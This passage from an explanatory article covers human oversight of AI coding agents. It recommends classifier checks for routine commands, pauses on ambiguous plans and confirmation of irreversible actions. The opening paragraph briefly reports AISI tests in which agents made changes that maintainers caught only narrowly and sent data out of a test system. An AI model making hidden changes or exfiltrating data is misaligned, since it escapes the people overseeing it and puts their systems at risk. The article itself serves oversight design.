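One success does not show how often maintainers catch such changes. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It learned of the incident when automated security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and is now adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. The tests also used settings unavailable to the public, so they do not show how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use.

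### Decisions that merit a person's attention

People should not have to review actions that are easy to undo, such as edits to a project under version control. A classifier is a better first check on routine commands because it doesn't get tired. People can then review the few decisions where their judgment helps.

The first pause comes before the work starts, when the agent proposes a plan or the instructions are ambiguous. Only the user knows which of two reasonable readings they meant, and 57% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted agents to pause when instructions were unclear. Users already reject plans often enough to suggest that they read them. The agent may still depart from an approved plan, so the actions that follow also need to be checked.

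People should also confirm actions that are hard to reverse or that affect others, such as deleting shared data, changing a live system or sending confidential files outside the company. In the same survey, 65% wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. For these actions, the software should ask even if the classifier has marked the action as already approved by the user, because mistakes about approval caused most of the misses that Anthropic examined. The prompt should show what will change and whether anyone can undo it. For example, it could read "Delete 14 branches from the shared server, with no backup", since a line of code may not give the user enough information to decide.

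Someone should review an agent's finished work before other people depend on it. Where the consequences are serious, the reviewer should be someone other than the person who ran the agent, and should have enough time to run the code and the authority to reject it.
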